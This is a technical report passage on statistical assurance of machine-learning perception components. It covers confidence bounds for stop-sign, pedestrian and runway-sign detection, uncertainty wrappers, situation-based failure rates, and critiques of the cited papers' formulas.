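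The unsafe event is that the component misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. A false detection does not count, because it only makes the car brake needlessly. A miss with a warning does not count either, because the rest of the car is supposed to react. The safety target is a failure probability of 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, a car that passes ten stop signs a day would miss one without warning about once every 50 days (this report's calculation). Kläs and colleagues point out that other parts of the system, such as a second source of information, can still prevent an accident.

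### The binomial bound

Suppose that the network misses each stop-sign image independently, with the same probability p. The probability that it misses at most k of n images is

F(k; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from n. For a given k, this probability falls as p rises, because a worse network is less likely to miss so few. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which F has fallen to 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001. Statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the true failure probability were higher than the bound, a count this low would occur in fewer than one test in 10,000.

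In the simplest case, when the test has no misses, F is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound drops to 0.002 once n reaches 4,601 images.

With 100,000 images, a network whose failure probability is exactly 0.002 misses 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. For 99.99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.002, the count has to be about 3.7 standard deviations below 200, or roughly 147. The exact binomial distribution gives a maximum of 149 misses. Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 149, so their maximum is one lower.

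The gap between 149 and 200 is an allowance for epistemic uncertainty, and it becomes proportionally smaller with more test images. With a million images, the limit would be about 1,835 misses, or 0.0018 of the images instead of 0.0015. The allowance makes the test harder for the developer to pass. A network with a true failure probability of 0.0015 fails the 100,000-image test about half the time, and a network needs a true failure probability of about 0.0012 to have a more than 99% chance of passing.

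As in the example of the train in fog, the count of misses already includes those caused by aleatory uncertainty, provided the test is representative and the labels include even the signs partly obscured by glare.

### Inputs outside the intended scope

The test provides no evidence about places and conditions that it did not sample. Kläs and colleagues define the scope, which corresponds to the operational design domain, as public streets in Germany. The car may meet untested conditions if it crosses into France, if Germany changes the design of its stop signs, or if new kinds of buildings and vehicles alter the scenes around the signs.

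Let s be the probability that an input lies outside the scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it, so Kläs and colleagues count every such input as a failure:

failure probability ≤ p(1 − s) + s = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s).

The right-hand form is easy to check. The component is safe only when the input is in scope *and* the network does not miss the sign. Setting the expression equal to the target T and solving for p gives the highest test bound the assessor can accept:

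p ≤ (T − s)/(1 − s) = (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015.

In this notation, equation 4 in the paper simplifies the failure probability to 1 − p(1 − s), which would give 99.85% for p = 0.0015. This would be correct if p were the probability that the network does *not* miss the sign, so the printed equation is probably missing a bar over a symbol. The paper's numerical results follow the correct formula.

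An out-of-scope probability s of 0.0005 uses up a quarter of the target, and Kläs and colleagues expect s to grow over time. When s reaches 0.001, the permitted test bound is about 0.001, and at 0.002 even a perfect network misses the target. An approval based on this argument will therefore expire unless the developer keeps extending the test. Counting every French stop sign as a miss is surely too pessimistic, since French stop signs look much like German ones. The developer can avoid this penalty by collecting French images, testing on them and adding France to the scope.

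### Warnings while the car is driving

Software that monitors the network can flag some of its misses. If it warns about a share d of the misses within the scope, the failure probability is at most

p(1 − s)(1 − d) + s.

The paper's version subtracts p·d where it should subtract p·d·(1 − s). This overstates how much the warnings reduce the failure probability, but here only by 3 in 10 million.

To estimate d, Kläs and colleagues suppose that 200 of the 100,000 images produce misses and that the monitor flags 85 of those misses, or 42.5%. With 99.99% confidence, they can claim only that d is at least about 30%. This raises the permitted test bound from 0.0015 to about 0.0021.

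There is a problem with this example. A test with 200 misses has an upper bound of about 0.0026, so the component that supplied the evidence for the warnings would itself fail the relaxed test. A consistent example would have 150 misses, 64 of them with a warning. The bound on misses is then 0.0020, the lower bound on d is 0.28, and the permitted test bound is just under 0.0021, so the component passes. (These figures and the next ones are the author's own.)

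It is simpler to test the network and its monitor as one unit and count only the misses without a warning. In the consistent example there are 86 such misses, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0013, below the limit of 0.0015. Multiplying the two separate bounds gives about 0.0014, so testing the network and monitor together also leaves more margin. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves a related result for language models. If engineers fix the thresholds for accepting an answer beforehand, a single Clopper–Pearson bound covers the errors among the accepted answers. The guarantee does not hold if they tune the thresholds on the test data.

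A monitor can also check whether the car has left the scope. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of the out-of-scope cases occur outside Germany and that satellite positioning detects 99% of these. The monitor would then detect 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases, which would raise the permitted test bound to about 0.0025.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A snow-covered stop sign may fool both the network and the person who labelled the image. The test then records a correct answer where there was a miss. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a miss, so that

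true failure probability ≤ failure probability according to the labels + probability of a wrong label.

They set the probability of a wrong label at 0.001. This has a larger effect than any other term:

| Terms included | Permitted test bound | Misses allowed in 100,000 | Permitted bound with label errors | Misses allowed with label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
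| Plus use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Plus warnings about misses | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| Plus position check | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

The bounds are from the paper. The counts are the author's own arithmetic and could be off by one. (For the first row, Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 149 and fewer than 64.)

The 0.0011 in the third row is correct only if the monitor also flags 30% of the hidden misses, but the engineers measured that rate only on misses the labels revealed. If the monitor flags none of the hidden misses, the limit is about 0.0007.

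Labelling can also leave aleatory uncertainty out of the count. If a lorry or fog hides the sign completely, the annotator will label the image "no stop sign", and the image will never reach a test set made up of stop-sign images. The engineers can recover these cases by labelling from a map of known signs, or from later frames in which the sign is visible. Otherwise the label term has to cover them, and 0.001 may be far too small. Even the lowest estimate of KITTI's pedestrian label error rate is about ninety times the 0.002 target.

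### The uncertainty wrapper

A fixed warning rate is the same on a clear afternoon as on a rainy night. Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper in 2019 to estimate uncertainty separately for each output. The wrapper is a program around the network that does not use the network's internals. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how the wrapper's quality model measures conditions such as rain or dirt on the lens, using a rain sensor or another network. A decision tree sorts the input into a group with similar conditions, for example "heavy rain, small sign". For each group, engineers have already counted the network's errors on separate calibration images and computed an upper confidence bound on the error rate. Another model estimates whether the input is in scope, and the wrapper combines the two results. If the combined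 figure is too high, the component issues a warning.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate this with a network that reports the same speed limit, 50, in three situations. The wrapper's upper bounds on the error probability are 100%, 0.2% and 1.7%, at 99.99% confidence. Only the 0.2% bound would meet a target of 0.002.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, evaluated an extended wrapper on German traffic signs. They used series of 29 or 30 photographs, each series showing a car's approach to one sign, and added nine kinds of artificial disturbance, such as haze, darkness and motion blur, in combinations based on German weather records. The network misclassified 7.89% of the images. Taking a majority vote over all images of the sign so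 far reduced this to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Besides the weather, the wrapper used information from the votes, such as how many earlier images agreed with the current answer. For 65.9% of the cases, it could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence.

This is a good result for such a weak network, but it is 3.6 times the stop-sign target and holds at a lower confidence level. The two figures also cover different failures, since Groß and colleagues counted every confusion between signs. If a car accepted only outputs with the 0.72% guarantee, it would receive a warning in the other 34.1% of cases.

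Each group needs enough images for its own bound, which limits how finely the data can be split. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per group. Even with no errors in 200 images, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 3.4% (own calculation). The estimate can also jump at the edge of a group, for example when the rain sensor gives a slightly higher reading. Fraunhofer IESE (2022), the institute where Kläs works, tried to smooth out these jumps on simulated pedestrian images by averaging over neighbouring groups. In one of its examples, groups with uncertainties of 0.08, 0.24 and 0.57 have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an average of about 0.24. The smoothed estimate is more plausible near an edge, but it is too low if the input belongs to the group with the highest uncertainty.

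The main alternative is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the uncertainty wrapper. The wrapper gave the more reliable estimate for a single answer, a task that conformal prediction was not made for, and combining the two methods gave the best sets.

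Evaluations since 2025 have mostly covered other methods. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* (2025) compared four methods of estimating uncertainty on six datasets, and the simplest method performed best. Assessors do not yet have a finished international standard for deciding which of these estimates to accept, but Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to one, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

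### Measurement and judgement

The 99.99% confidence applies only to terms that come from counting. The miss rate and the share of misses with a warning both qualify. (Since each bound has its own 0.01% chance of being wrong, the two together hold with at least 99.98% confidence.)

A team can measure the label-error rate by having several people label the same images, but Kläs and colleagues put no confidence bound on the value they use. If a team rechecks 10,000 labels and finds 10 wrong, the observed error rate is 0.001, as in the paper, but the upper bound at 99.99% confidence is about 0.0028, which is more than the whole target. The team would have to recheck many more labels or correct the wrong ones.

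Experts estimate the probability of leaving the scope with the help of fleet data, such as where cars have driven and how often signs have changed. Kläs and colleagues ask the experts to be pessimistic enough to match the confidence level, but nobody can check whether an expert's 0.0005 is a 99.99% bound. In the second row of the table, label errors and use outside the scope account for 0.0015 of the 0.002 target, so three quarters of the target depends on numbers without a statistical guarantee.

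The position check also rests partly on judgement, though good data exist about where cars go. Kläs and colleagues give no credit to more elaborate out-of-scope detectors, because there is no representative sample of everything outside the scope to test them on. Later results support this decision. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a detector that compares batches of images with the training data. Its uncertainty score was at most 0.11 for German traffic signs and at least 0.88 for photographs of house numbers. The score was only 0.43 to 0.47 in a second experiment, which used a person detector and street scenes that were more like its training images. A redesigned stop sign would be a much subtler change than a house number, and neither experiment measured how often the detector would catch it.

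### Thirty pictures of one sign

The binomial formula assumes independent images, but a car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, and a muddy sign is muddy in every frame. Groß and colleagues found strong dependence between errors within a series. If the ten votes had been independent, with an error rate of 7.89% each, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time (this report's calculation), instead of 3.69%.

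*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a common correction. If N images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group, the test is worth about

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. In its example, 600 brain recordings in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth about 48.

Suppose the 100,000 stop-sign images show 3,333 signs, 30 times each. If the outcomes for images of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the test is equivalent to one with about 6,450 independent images. At 99.99% confidence, a test of that size allows one miss, a rate almost ten times lower than 149 in 100,000. If all the images of a sign succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to one with 3,333 independent images and cannot pass, because even a test without misses needs 4,601.

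This correction is only rough. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that it describes the spread of an average and does not determine the probability of seeing no failures, which is what matters for a nearly perfect detector. It is safer to count each physical sign once, as a success or a failure over the whole approach, and apply the binomial bound to the signs. The wrapper's guarantees need the same treatment. Groß and colleagues calibrated it on 392 series, reusing each 28 times with different weather. If the images of each sign were either all right or all wrong, 392 signs without an error would support a bound of 1.7% at best, well above 0.72%. The real dependence is weaker because the weather varied, but some of the stated confidence is probably unjustified.

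Dependence between training and test images makes a detector look better than it is. In simulations for *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026), stronger correlation between neighbouring parts of an image lowered the error on randomly held-out parts but raised the error on fresh images. A team that tests stop-sign recognition should therefore use test images from streets that don't appear in the training data. Even then, streets chosen for convenience are not a random sample of German streets. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that small biases in how people collect images can outweigh the benefit of a very large sample.

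### Where the risk goes after a warning

In the formula, a miss with a warning counts as safe, but the car still has to respond to the warning. Kläs and colleagues mention slowing down, asking the driver to take over, performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre, or switching to a simpler algorithm with proven safety. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) likewise treats estimating uncertainty and handling it as complementary tasks, like detecting an error and correcting it.

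Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network misses 0.2% of stop signs and the monitor warns about 30% of those misses. Then 0.14% of signs are missed without a warning and 0.06% with one. If the driver fails to react to one warning in ten, another 0.006% of signs become dangerous, for a total of 0.146%. If the driver fails half the time, the total is 0.17%. A warning therefore reduces risk only when the response to it works. The component's test did not cover that response, so the response needs its own failure probability, measured in the conditions that trigger warnings.

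The target also puts no limit on needless warnings. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the network safe but useless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges a monitor both by its safety gain and by how much it reduces the system's availability. Needless warnings can also affect safety, because a driver who hears them often may stop reacting. The assurance case should state a limit on them alongside the 0.002.

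### How the margin disappears

A network that misses 180 of 100,000 stop signs fails the criterion of Kläs and colleagues. Its observed failure rate is 0.0018, below the target of 0.002, but the upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.0024. If a network's true failure probability is exactly 0.002, comparing the observed rate with the target would approve it about half the time, while the criterion would approve it once in 10,000 tests.

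Assessors can make the same mistake with warning rates. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures in which a driving system's perception went wrong without an error message. The observed detection rate is 93.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the result supports a rate of only about 63% (the author's own arithmetic). An assessor who uses the observed rate will expect 6.5% of such failures to pass without a warning, but at that confidence the evidence cannot rule out 37%.

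Leaving out an error source is worse than this, because no amount of testing will reveal the omission. A component with 149 misses just passes the basic test, with a bound of 0.002. If wrong labels hide a further failure probability of 0.001 and the car is outside the scope with probability 0.0005, the bound on the failure probability is about 0.0035, 75% above the target.

Double credit usually happens when two teams each account for the same warning. Suppose the component team counts only misses without a warning and reports 0.0014. The system team then assumes that the warning catches 30% of misses, and multiplies 0.0014 by 0.7 to get 0.00098. This second reduction is invalid because the 0.0014 already excludes misses with a warning. The assessor can prevent this by recording where each safeguard enters the calculation. In the hazard-rate formula, the warning belongs either in the failure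 probability or in the probability that nothing else catches the error. If it goes in the failure probability, the system's calculation must still include the chance that the car or driver fails to respond to it.

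## A street-scene detector: failure rates that differ by situation

The binomial bound for stop signs applies to an average over all the conditions in the test, so it holds only while the car meets those conditions in the same proportions. In an invented example, a pedestrian detector has a failure probability of 0.01 in clear weather and 0.2 in heavy rain. Where it rains heavily 5% of the time, the average is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195. Where it rains heavily 20% of the time, the average is 0.048. A developer who tested in the drier place would need both failure rates, not just their average, to calculate the second figure from weather records without a new test.

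The average can mislead in the drier place too, because misses cluster. If the car meets two people in the same weather, it misses both with probability 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.2², or about 0.0021. Squaring the average gives 0.00038, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a procedure for keeping a separate failure rate for each situation. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations by combining a few conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. In each situation, the engineers count the component's successes and failures to estimate its failure probability. They also count how often each situation occurs, which gives the operational profile, and use these frequencies as weights to calculate the overall failure probability. New data from the field update both the failure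 probabilities and the weights.

The general method calculates the frequency of a combination of conditions by multiplying the frequencies of its parts, which assumes that they are independent. Weather is often not independent of the other conditions. If 2% of driving hours are foggy and 8% fall at dawn or dusk, multiplication gives 0.16% for fog at dawn or dusk. If half of all fog occurs at those times, the true figure is 1%, about six times higher (the author's own example). Counting the combinations directly avoids this error.

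### Belief, disbelief and uncommitted mass

CUBICS records its evidence in subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps track of how much evidence stands behind a number. After r successes and s failures, the evidence for the claim "the component works" has three parts that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + W)

disbelief = s/(r + s + W)

uncommitted mass = W/(r + s + W)

The constant W is usually 2 when there are two possible outcomes. If the detector finds 5 people in fog and misses 17, the belief is 5/24 = 0.21, the disbelief 17/24 = 0.71 and the uncommitted mass 2/24 = 0.08. The expected success probability is the belief plus a share of the uncommitted mass, normally half, which gives 0.25.

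This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, a rule that goes back to Laplace. The uncommitted mass depends only on the number of observations, so it cannot replace an upper confidence bound. A value of 0.08 means there were 22 observations, and an assessor still has to work out how high the failure probability could be.

Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use the same formulas for a detector of traffic cones but change how new evidence enters them. Their monitor looks at ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. A violation immediately lowers the belief by more than an ordinary count would, and the belief then recovers slowly. This is sensible for an alarm, but the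 resulting belief no longer estimates how often the detector works, so it should not go into a hazard-rate calculation.

### What the experiments found

Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS by simulating 5,000 operating cycles in the eight situations, with a failure probability fixed in advance for each situation. The estimates started from almost no evidence and converged towards the true values, but stayed less certain in the rarer situations. This mainly checked that the method counts correctly, since the simulation satisfied all of the method's assumptions and the true situation was always known.

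For a more realistic test, they trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled driving images with notes on weather and time of day. They tested it on the 10,000 validation images and counted each labelled person as one trial. The counts and the uncommitted mass below are theirs. The percentages are this report's calculations and treat the people as independent.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Share missed | 95% confidence interval | Uncommitted mass |
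|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 35% | 34–35% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 35% | 34–36% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 42% | 37–47% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 77% | 55–92% | 0.0833 |

The pooled failure rate of 35% is far too low for fog at dawn or dusk, where even the lower end of the interval is 55%. Herd and colleagues class this situation as one where detection appears adequate but the evidence is thin, which their own counts don't support. A sample of 22 people is enough to establish that the detector is worse in this fog, unless most of them come from the same few images.

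Fog barely affects the pooled miss rate, though. It accounts for 17 of the 8,549 misses, and leaving it out would change the rate by about 0.04 percentage points. The miss rate on rainy nights is only 7 percentage points higher than on clear days. Even on clear days, the detector misses a third of people, probably because many are far away or partly hidden. Distance may therefore be a better way to divide the data than weather. In fog, the four-sensor network of Palladin and colleagues also did much worse at long range. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a nearby, fully visible pedestrian matters more than a distant, hidden one, but they count the two equally.

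Herd and colleagues also compared the pooled result with the weighted average over situations. Both necessarily gave a detection probability of 0.6532, because the weights came from the same test images. The weighted version had 21 times as much uncommitted mass, and they conclude that the pooled figure can be overconfident.

This conclusion doesn't follow if the car meets the same mix of situations as the test. When trials are independent random draws from that mix, the number of misses has a binomial distribution even if the failure rates differ between situations, so the pooled bound is correct for the average. Most of the 21-fold gap probably comes from the formula. A situation with n of the N observations has an uncommitted mass of about 2/n and a weight of n/N, so it adds about 2/N to the weighted average. With about 20 situations, the total is about 20 times the pooled value of 2/N,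 whatever the failure rates are.

Pooling the data gives overconfident estimates when the mix of situations changes, as in the rain example. This is the main practical reason for dividing the data, but it still lacks a direct test because Herd and colleagues did not test a changed mix.

### Misjudged weather

Dividing the data only helps if each observation is assigned to the right situation. When the weather is uncertain, CUBICS splits the observation between the possible situations. If the car's estimate is 80% clear weather and 20% heavy rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 of a failure in heavy rain.

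This split ignores that a miss makes rain more likely. With the failure probabilities from the opening example, 0.01 in clear weather and 0.2 in rain, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.2/0.048, or 83%, that a miss happened in rain. CUBICS would still assign 80% of the miss to clear weather.

Suppose it rains heavily 5% of the time and a weather sensor is right 90% of the time in either condition. The sensor then correctly reports rain in 4.5% of all observations and wrongly reports it in 9.5%. The failure rate in the "rain" data is therefore about 0.07 instead of 0.2. Splitting each observation between rain and clear weather according to the correct probability of rain gives about 0.065, which is no better, and more data will not correct either figure.

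The average for the original place is still right, because the errors cancel. They no longer cancel when the car moves to the place where it rains 20% of the time. The "rain" and "clear" rates, 0.071 and 0.011, predict an average of 0.023 there, less than half the true 0.048. Engineers who have measured the sensor's error rates can solve for the true rates, but they have to do this before they change the weights. (All of these figures are the author's own.)

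In their sensitivity test, Herd and colleagues reassigned up to half of the clear-day evidence to other situations. The estimates for those situations became too optimistic, especially where there was little evidence. The researchers still judge that misclassification mostly makes the situations look alike, without making the results falsely precise. They report that the uncommitted mass rises as more evidence is misplaced.

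In their formulas, however, wrongly labelling 1% of the clear-day evidence as fog at dawn or dusk raises the expected detection probability for that fog from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers the uncommitted mass from 0.083 to 0.030. At 3%, the fog appears slightly safer than rain at night (own calculation). A small share of wrong weather labels can therefore make the most dangerous situation look ordinary and well tested.

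Field data can also undercount misses. A developer can run the detector in shadow mode, where the car records its outputs but does not act on them. A missed person is counted only if another sensor or a later frame reveals them, and fog may prevent that too. Fleet records may also lack detail about the failures they do contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference, a method for computing worst-case reliability claims, to such records and warns that attempts to use coarse data cautiously can still lead to optimistic claims.

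### A Bayesian network for valet parking

CUBICS does not specify which conditions to divide by. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive them from the accident they want to prevent. Their example is a self-parking car that might hit a pedestrian stepping out from behind an object. They trace the collision back through a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combine to cause it, and keep the conditions that affect those events. They then give each condition measurable limits. Fog, for example, has five levels, from visibility above 1,610 m to below 60 m, and rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour.

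The fault tree then becomes a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables leading to it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any combination:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | the variables leading to xᵢ).

While driving, the car enters the observed weather, light and speed into the network, which uses Bayes' rule to update the confidence in the detector. The network can represent links between conditions, such as fog being more common at dawn. CUBICS leaves out these links when it multiplies frequencies.

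The source of the numbers is the weak point. Experts fill in the first tables, and simulation data can refine them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in the driving simulator CARLA, but they report no measured miss rates to check its confidence values against. The network also combines the weather, how well the data cover relevant scenarios, and how much the detector's output varies when parts of the detector are randomly switched off. A confidence of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the detector misses one person in ten, and it cannot replace the failure probability in a hazard-rate calculation.

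Limits learned from simulation need checking too. One example rule from Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the operational design domain, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same lighting if there is little rain. In heavier rain, the rules allow these higher speeds when visibility is at most 2,615 m but forbid them when visibility is better. An engineer would be unlikely to write that rule, so it is probably an accident of the simulated data.

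### Very small cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divided the inputs far more finely. Their cells are small regions of the input space, each containing images that differ only slightly in their pixel values. The formula is again a weighted sum:

failure probability = Σ (probability of an input in cell i) × (failure probability within cell i).

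To estimate the second factor, Dong and colleagues make small random changes to an input and count how often the network's answer is wrong. This requires a correct answer for the whole cell, so the method assumes that every cell has only one true label. To justify this assumption, they point out that in common image datasets, examples of different classes are always some minimum distance apart, and they make the cells smaller than that distance.

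Ambiguous images violate the assumption. The smeared frames in the first section look the same whether they show a person or a post, so no cell is small enough to separate the two.

If a cell contains examples with different labels, Dong and colleagues set its failure probability to 1. This is cautious, since a network that answers "post" misses a person in only 30% of these frames. However, it works only if the data contain both labels. With three labelled frames in the cell, there is a 37% chance that all three have the same label, and a single frame can have only one. If the only label is "post" and the network agrees, the cell's estimated failure probability is near zero, and the total leaves out the aleatory misses. A better calculation would give each cell a probability for each label, based on labels from several annotators or on what later turned out to be there.

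Cells without any labelled example cause a different error. The method takes the network's most frequent answer in such a cell as the true label, so a cell in which the network is consistently wrong counts as a success. This may explain why the estimated failure probabilities are well below the test errors. On an artificial dataset with 62,500 cells, the network had a test error of 1.8%, but the method put its failure probability at 0.49%, with an upper bound at 97.5% confidence that was barely higher. On another artificial dataset, the figures were 8% and 0.83%. Dong and colleagues take the low error inside the cells as a sign that the network is robust to small changes. But they also assume that the data follow the operational profile, in which case the failure probability should be close to the test error, so an assessor should trust the test error.

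Weighting raised the average over the 62,500 cells from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the network made most of its errors in the region where inputs were most common.

For photographs, there are too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues compressed images from a simulated underwater robot to eight numbers each, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells around existing images. Before choosing the cell size, they removed images with more than one label. Those images contained several objects, as most street scenes do, and were not necessarily ambiguous.

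### The price of fine division

Every extra condition multiplies the number of situations, so ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024. Showing with 99.99% confidence that the detector met the stop-sign target of 0.002 required at least 4,601 images without a miss. Showing the same for each of eight situations would take 36,808 images, and for each of 1,024 situations about 4.7 million.

With a fixed amount of data, the bounds widen instead, as they do for the groups in the uncertainty wrapper. If 10,000 independent trials without a miss are spread evenly over 100 situations, the 95% upper bound is about 0.03 for each situation, compared with 0.0003 for all the trials together. About five of the 100 bounds could also be wrong by chance, since each has a 5% risk of being wrong.

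In situations with the fewest examples, the prior assumption largely determines the result. The BDD100K test images included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues still obtain an expected detection probability of 0.33, which comes entirely from the imaginary success they add to the counts. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, changing the prior detection probability from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate from 0.22 to 0.28. On clear days, the same change moves it by only 0.0004.

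They suggest hierarchical models as a remedy, in which similar situations share evidence. A result from light fog would then count partly towards dense fog. This narrows the bounds, but only by assuming how similar the two are, and the detector's failure rate may rise suddenly at some level of fog. It is usually safer to collect more images of the rare situation or to exclude it from the operational design domain.

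A coarse situation such as "rain at night" includes both people in dark clothing and people in reflective jackets, so its failure probability changes if the share of people in dark clothing changes. CUBICS also gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimates adjust slowly when a camera ages or traffic changes.

An assessor who needs only an overall bound for a new profile can multiply the pooled bound by the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common, instead of adding up a separate bound for every situation. Suppose a test of 3,000 people, 150 of them in heavy rain, has no misses. The pooled 95% bound on the failure probability is about 0.001. For a place where it rains heavily 20% of the time instead of 5%, the worst case that fits the test is that all the failures occur in rain. The failure probability in rain could then be as high as 0.02, which gives an overall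 bound of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 (the author's own calculation). This is four times the pooled bound because heavy rain is four times as common as in the test. Dividing the clear-weather trials more finely would not raise the bound, as long as no situation becomes more than four times as common.

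## Runway signs: from an aircraft safety objective to an error rate per image

Kläs and colleagues assumed the stop-sign target of 0.002. Aviation engineers have to derive their target from a safety objective for the whole aircraft, and Pai shows how to do this for a network that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. These signs mark places that aircraft must not enter, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. A camera at the front of the aircraft supplies the images, and a controller warns the crew when the network has detected a sign in enough of them.

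The pilots should see the sign anyway, and the warning is there in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing warning as a minor failure, with an objective of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour. A system with more authority would face a stricter objective. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an earlier study of a similar system, considered three versions with different development assurance levels, which set how rigorous the development process must be, from E (least) to A (most). The first version met level D, the level for minor failures. The second, with more automation, falls under level C, and the third, which feeds an autonomous aircraft's decisions, falls under B or A. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) lists the matching objectives for large helicopters: 10⁻⁵ per flight hour at level C, 10⁻⁷ at B and 10⁻⁹ at A. Pai's system can also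 brake by itself, but he leaves that function out of the analysis.

### From the flight hour to a single sign

Pai corrects a fault tree from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The top event in his version is a malfunction of the warning. Its possible causes include a faulty cockpit indication, hardware failures and a malfunction of the sign detection. By convention, only hardware failures are given probabilities in such a tree, but Pai assigns them to the network's failures too.

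The tree allows the network component 0.0004 failures per flight. Pai assumes that a flight lasts four hours and involves two No Entry signs, and arrives at 0.0002 per taxi operation. He does not spell out the arithmetic, but the numbers fit if the component receives a tenth of the hourly objective:

0.001 per hour × 0.1 × 4 hours = 0.0004 per flight

0.0004 per flight ÷ 2 signs = 0.0002 per sign.

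On this reading, a "taxi operation" is one approach to one sign.

Pai's main correction is to count a missing warning as a malfunction, like a false one. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated it as a loss of the warning function, but a system can be switched on and working normally and still miss a sign. The budget of 0.0004 should then cover both missing and false warnings, yet Pai allocates all of it to missed signs. He acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

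### Six detections in twelve images

The component looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them, in any order. Engineers call this a K-of-M rule. The window is short. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react covers 46 m, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. Pai requires detection from at most 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images. The camera system must therefore process about ten images a second. (This reconstruction is the author's own, from the parameters Pai lists.)

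Suppose that the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows the same binomial formula as in the stop-sign test. The warning fails when at most 5 images contain a detection, which means at least 7 misses, so

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

At p = 0.124 the sum is about 0.0002, so a network that misses the sign in about one image in eight just meets the objective. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, where the sum is 0.00005, a quarter of the objective.

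A different confirmation rule would change the permitted miss probability. The table below also shows how often each rule would confirm a sign that isn't there, if the network falsely detected one in 5% of images, again independently. (The 5% is invented and the calculations are the author's own. Pai gives slightly higher miss probabilities for the first and last rows, 0.177 and 0.087.)

| Detections required in 12 images | Highest permitted miss probability per image | False confirmations per 12 images |
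|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.00018 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.000011 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.0000005 |

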